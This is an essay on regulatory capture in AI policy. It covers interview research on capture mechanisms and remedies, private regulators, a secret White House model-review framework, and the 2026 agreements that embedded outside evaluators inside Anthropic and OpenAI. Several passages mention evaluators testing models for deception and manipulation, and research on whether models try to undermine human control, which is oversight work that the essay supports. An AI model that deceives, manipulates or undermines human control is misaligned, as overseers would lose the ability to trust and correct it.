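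Much would depend on which companies the law covered. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that a fixed technical threshold covers more firms, including smaller ones, as today's most advanced capabilities become cheap. Its author, Dean Ball, would therefore regulate leading companies rather than particular models. That would partly answer Sacks's objection, but not the worry that the companies would help write the rules.

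Others think that the accusation of capture mainly helps opponents of regulation. Wei and colleagues suspected some companies of using it this way, and the LessWrong post on *reverse regulatory capture* suggests checking whether someone's public position changed when their financial interests did. The test is sensible, but the post's author declined to give examples of the tactic when a reader asked. A critic with a financial motive may also be right about what a rule would do.

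A more general argument does not depend on anyone's motives. Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) warns that AI safety rules are themselves susceptible to capture. *Law Proofing the Future*, which cites Metcalf, concludes that legislators should mostly leave AI to existing general law, such as fraud, contract and negligence law. Large companies have a strong incentive to shape any new AI statute, while each member of the public loses too little to put up much resistance.

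This remedy has a weakness because companies can also work around general law, which protects the public only if someone can enforce it. Yew and Judge describe how a company might use encryption, synthetic data or training spread across users' own devices to argue that privacy or copyright rules do not apply to it. The many disputes over existing law in Birhane and colleagues' sample raise the same concern, although a reported dispute does not prove a violation.

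Yew and Judge's main contribution is to explain how safety work can help companies avoid binding rules. Companies present their safety tests as rigorous enough to justify trusting voluntary commitments. They also call the science of testing "nascent", which gives government a reason to fund research and postpone legislation. Amodei gave this as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" in his 2024 response to SB 1047. Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless, and a company can consistently hold both views, since a test can inform its decisions and still be too crude to write into law. Their account fits Amodei's position in 2024 better than his position in 2026, when he asked for mandatory assessments and outside testing. Anthropic's response to an actual bill with those requirements would be better evidence than either statement.

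In a related criticism, the AI Now Institute treats the safety-testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US government in August 2024 as a sign that officials were letting industry lead. It contrasts these agreements with the fight against SB 1047. Companies that prefer voluntary cooperation to legal duties would behave this way. However, OpenAI and Anthropic did not represent the whole industry, and opposition to one bill could also reflect objections to how it was drafted.

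### Private regulators

Having several private regulators is one answer to the risk that companies will capture a single government regulator. Under Ball's plan, a developer could choose to be certified by a private body that the government authorises and oversees. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. Several bodies would compete, so capturing one would not give a company control of the whole system.

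*Both eyes open* (2023) likewise argues that a market of many private regulators with overlapping responsibilities is more likely to resist capture than a single public regulator. This argument is informal, and the paper's mathematical model does not include capture. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) also favours such a system but concedes the main objection, that regulators trying to sell their services to AI companies may help those companies cheat. It replies that a government could watch five or ten regulators more easily than 1,000 companies, if it had enough money.

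Competition could make the problem worse if developers are free to pick the most lenient body. Yew and Judge compare industry-backed testing to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds, giving the agencies a strong incentive to rate them well. Competition among the agencies did not prevent this, because each could lose business to the others. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, but they depend on a government willing to discipline the private bodies, and companies can lobby that government too.

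### Access without a transcript

By 1 August 2026 the White House had completed a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful AI models before release. According to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, officials previewed it to selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and CDT, asked for it to be published. They included R Street and Public Citizen, which disagree about most technology policy. The coalition argued that secrecy could entrench the largest developers, since a company that knows the review process can prepare for it.

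The Next Web notes that publication might show hostile governments what reviewers look for, though officials could publish the procedure and timetable and withhold the tests. It also reports that an earlier plan for a mandatory 90-day review had become a voluntary 30-day one. That change suited developers, the largest of which had access to officials. But the administration was divided over who should regulate AI, and might have weakened the review for its own reasons.

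The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the framework and the legal authority behind it. If it wins, the public will learn what the rules are, but the documents may not record what companies asked for in conversation. Even a written request would not establish why officials adopted a rule. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a rule matching what one group wanted is not enough to establish capture, because officials may have wanted the same thing.

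## The proposed remedies and Deshpande's later policy writing

A government can make regulatory capture less likely without first proving that any particular rule resulted from it. Wei and colleagues end their findings with proposals to reduce the risk of capture, drawn from the interviews and from earlier research, much of it on other industries. For each mechanism that interviewees said companies were using, Wei asked what already limited it and whether those limits worked. The researchers call the proposals preliminary and offer them only as directions for further research.

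The preprint's summary table lists at least one specific remedy for ten of the 15 mechanisms. It recommends more research on procedural obstruction and the three kinds of cultural capture, although the authors tentatively suggest some measures against cultural capture in their discussion. The table marks private threats as not applicable to the United States.

| Remedy | Mechanisms it addresses | Support | Main difficulty |
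|---|---|---|---|
| Technical capacity in government and civil society | Information capture, and capture in general | The authors call it urgent | Companies may offer to pay for it |
| Independent funding, and computing power and data for academics | Academic capture; funding also addresses private regulator capture | Some interviewees and earlier research | Someone else has to pay |
| Disclosure of lobbying and gifts | Advocacy, donations, public relations, media capture | Most interviewees doubted it would be enough | It reveals contact, not its effect |
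| Stronger conflict-of-interest review | Revolving door | One interviewee and earlier research | It can cost government expertise |
| Early access for non-industry groups | Agenda-setting, information management, information overload | One interviewee stressed the early stage | It can slow policy |
| Watchdogs, independent rule review, public advocates | Many mechanisms | Mainly earlier research | Companies may influence these bodies too |

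Wei and colleagues give tallies for the mechanisms but not for the remedies, so it is hard to say how many interviewees supported each remedy beyond "most" or "many".

### Expertise and money

The paper suggests fully funding NIST so that government relies less on industry for technical knowledge, since an agency with its own engineers can check what a company tells it. A think-tank leader favoured public investment in AI infrastructure.

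An academic interviewee said that some government roles, including some held by congressional staff with technical backgrounds, have no funding or depend on outside money, which companies can supply. A company may fund these roles because it expects regulation anyway and a badly designed rule would hurt its business. But the former congressional staffer observed that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to pursue "the most extreme" forms of regulation. That could mean the experts spotted unworkable ideas, or that they shared industry's assumptions. An official could more easily tell which if the expert's salary did not come from a company with a stake in the answer.

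Academics depend on companies for computing power as well as money, so Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding, access to computing power and data, and more careers outside industry. The British expert supported independent funding for universities and think tanks, and the policy analyst supported it for auditors. A government can also cut a grant when it dislikes the results, but a researcher with several funders is harder to pressure than one who depends on a single company.

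### Disclosure and the revolving door

Most interviewees who discussed transparency requirements doubted that they would do enough to curb industry influence. An employee of an EU think tank thought that making lobbyists disclose meetings with officials would help slightly. The think-tank executive had attended dinners at which hosts stretched the limits on gifts "to their broadest definition". Wei and colleagues suggest that disclosing such events could make companies and officials more accountable. Another US think-tank expert was more optimistic, and cited the Lobbying Disclosure Act and the Foreign Agents Registration Act as strictly enforced laws that work.

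These views are compatible. Even if a register reliably records who met whom, the company can still have far more meetings than its critics. Someone has to read the register and act on it, which is probably why the authors pair disclosure with strong civil society groups. They also warn that direct limits on lobbying or donations may face legal barriers in the United States, where the Constitution protects the right to petition the government and courts treat much political spending as speech.

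Wei and colleagues propose addressing the revolving door with stricter, better-enforced limits on the jobs officials can take after leaving government, and with more money and AI training for ethics offices. The academic interviewee said that conflict-of-interest reviews are less rigorous for AI than for older fields because ethics offices do not know the industry or the variety of jobs in it. Reviewers will struggle to judge a job move if they cannot tell a safety researcher from a lobbyist with a technical title. The head of the French ethics authority acknowledged in the case of Cédric O that enforcement is also a problem.

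A ban on industry jobs for some years after government service might stop officials from favouring a future employer, but it might also deter good engineers from entering government. The authors say that any such limit must be balanced against government's need for expertise and for knowledge of what companies are doing. Better pay and working conditions would avoid this trade-off by giving officials a reason to stay, though few governments could match what AI companies pay.

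### Access and independent review

Information capture is easiest before anyone has written a bill. The policy executive at an EU think tank said this stage is potentially the most important because it determines what the draft law looks like, and that the most powerful companies could be more involved in it than others. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend giving non-industry groups access at this stage. They also suggest programmes that help consumers take part, and reporting requirements that let officials verify what companies tell them.

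Interviewees also supported notice-and-comment, the US procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, and responds to them when it issues the final rule. This lets anyone participate, but usually after the agency has decided what to propose. Companies can comment too, and with larger staffs. Alexander Love found that agencies mostly leave the binding text unchanged when they cite a comment, which is another reason not to expect much from this procedure alone.

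Wider participation also takes time, and the authors call for research into methods that would not unduly slow AI policy. A long consultation may suit a company that wants no regulation, the outcome many interviewees feared. A short, early consultation with groups that rarely get a meeting might do more good than a long one open to everybody.

Watchdogs, independent review of proposed rules, and public advocates put someone in the process whose job is to question an agency's conclusions or argue for the public. Wei and colleagues take these ideas mainly from research on regulation in general, so the value of these remedies for AI is largely untested. They also mention advisory boards, but a researcher at an EU think tank warned that a board with too many industry members could make capture easier.

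### Why cultural capture is harder to prevent

Many interviewees thought targeted measures against cultural capture were largely intractable. Wei and colleagues still suggest a few, including recruiting officials from more varied backgrounds, changing agency culture, and warning officials about this kind of influence. The policy analyst supported such warnings, but people who know that status can sway their judgment may not notice when it does.

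Technical capacity might help with one form of capture, because an official who can assess an engineering claim has less need to trust the speaker's reputation. It would not help with a politician who simply enjoys the company of a famous chief executive.

### The evaluator agreements of 2026

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and often examine the company's safeguards. If policymakers rely on their findings, a company's influence over its evaluators could lead to private regulator capture. The terms of these agreements give some idea of how independent evaluators can be when the companies they examine control their access.

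According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), the company gave "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto them, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

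On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of these agreements in detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. It can examine a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw written reasoning. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models.

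The ban on publishing those results is a serious restriction. If a model behaved dangerously inside OpenAI before its release, Transluce could tell the company but not the public. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it. The committee is above OpenAI's executives but is still part of the organisation.

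Both companies can therefore keep some findings out of a public report. Anthropic argues that some information could help malicious actors and that other information, such as details of computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. Withholding commercially sensitive information mainly protects the company rather than the public, so if a redaction clause covers both kinds, someone other than the company needs to judge which reason applies.

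The agreements differ more clearly in access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI's choice of partners and welcomed the voluntary programme, but agreed that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

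One useful safeguard is the right of evaluators to disclose what they were not shown or could not publish. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and can say whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right for its team of six, who will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine human control. Readers still won't see the redacted evidence, but they are more likely to know that a report is incomplete.

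METR's earlier work with Anthropic shows what private access can add. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of the same report. It considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's estimate but hid how close it was to the threshold. METR was able to publish this criticism, although Brinsa complains that the public received the verdict without the evidence.

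An evaluator's independence also depends on who pays it. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to models and free usage. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which will cover its computing costs. Anthropic, by contrast, is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has many other clients and may not depend on this contract, but it still has a reason to want it renewed.

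Unpaid evaluators can have other ties to AI companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Wei and colleagues would class this as a relationship network, which independent funding does not remove. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, whereas a bank cannot dismiss a government examiner. This is a strong argument against equating METR with a government examiner, but it does not show that METR's judgments favour Anthropic. METR's criticism of the August report is some evidence that it will say things the company might not like.

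An independent evaluator can also be wrong. Huo Jingnan's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports doubts about both the science of these tests and the field's independence. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which would at least make its agreement easier to compare with others.

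### Deshpande's work at CDT

Deshpande's publications at CDT concern how AI systems work and what developers disclose about them. In May 2025, Deshpande and Ruchika Joshi published a brief on AI agents, systems that can act for a user with limited supervision. An agent might book a trip using the person's email account and payment card. CDT's newsletter that month, *What Can AI Do For You?* (2025), said that systems able to act unsupervised were raising new questions about privacy, safety and how existing law applies. If an agent books the wrong flight or passes private messages to an airline, it may be unclear whether the user, the developer or the business that supplied the agent is responsible.

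In July 2025 Deshpande, Amy Winecoff and Miranda Bogen published a report on disclosing the rules that AI models are meant to follow and how safety training instils them. A developer might decide, for instance, that its model should refuse to help build weapons but answer ordinary chemistry questions. It can then train the model on examples of good answers, or reward answers that follow the rule. Publishing the rule lets outsiders judge whether it is sensible and compare it with what the model does. Information about the training helps them work out why the two differ. For example, a model may break a good rule because its training examples were poor.

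The CDT report is about documenting models, but it overlaps with a problem discussed in the 2024 paper, companies withholding information from officials. Disclosure would give officials more to check, though a developer may disclose little for reasons unrelated to policy. CDT's campaigns are also separate from Deshpande's research. CDT helped lead the coalition that asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing AI models, but this was the organisation's position, which Deshpande may or may not share.
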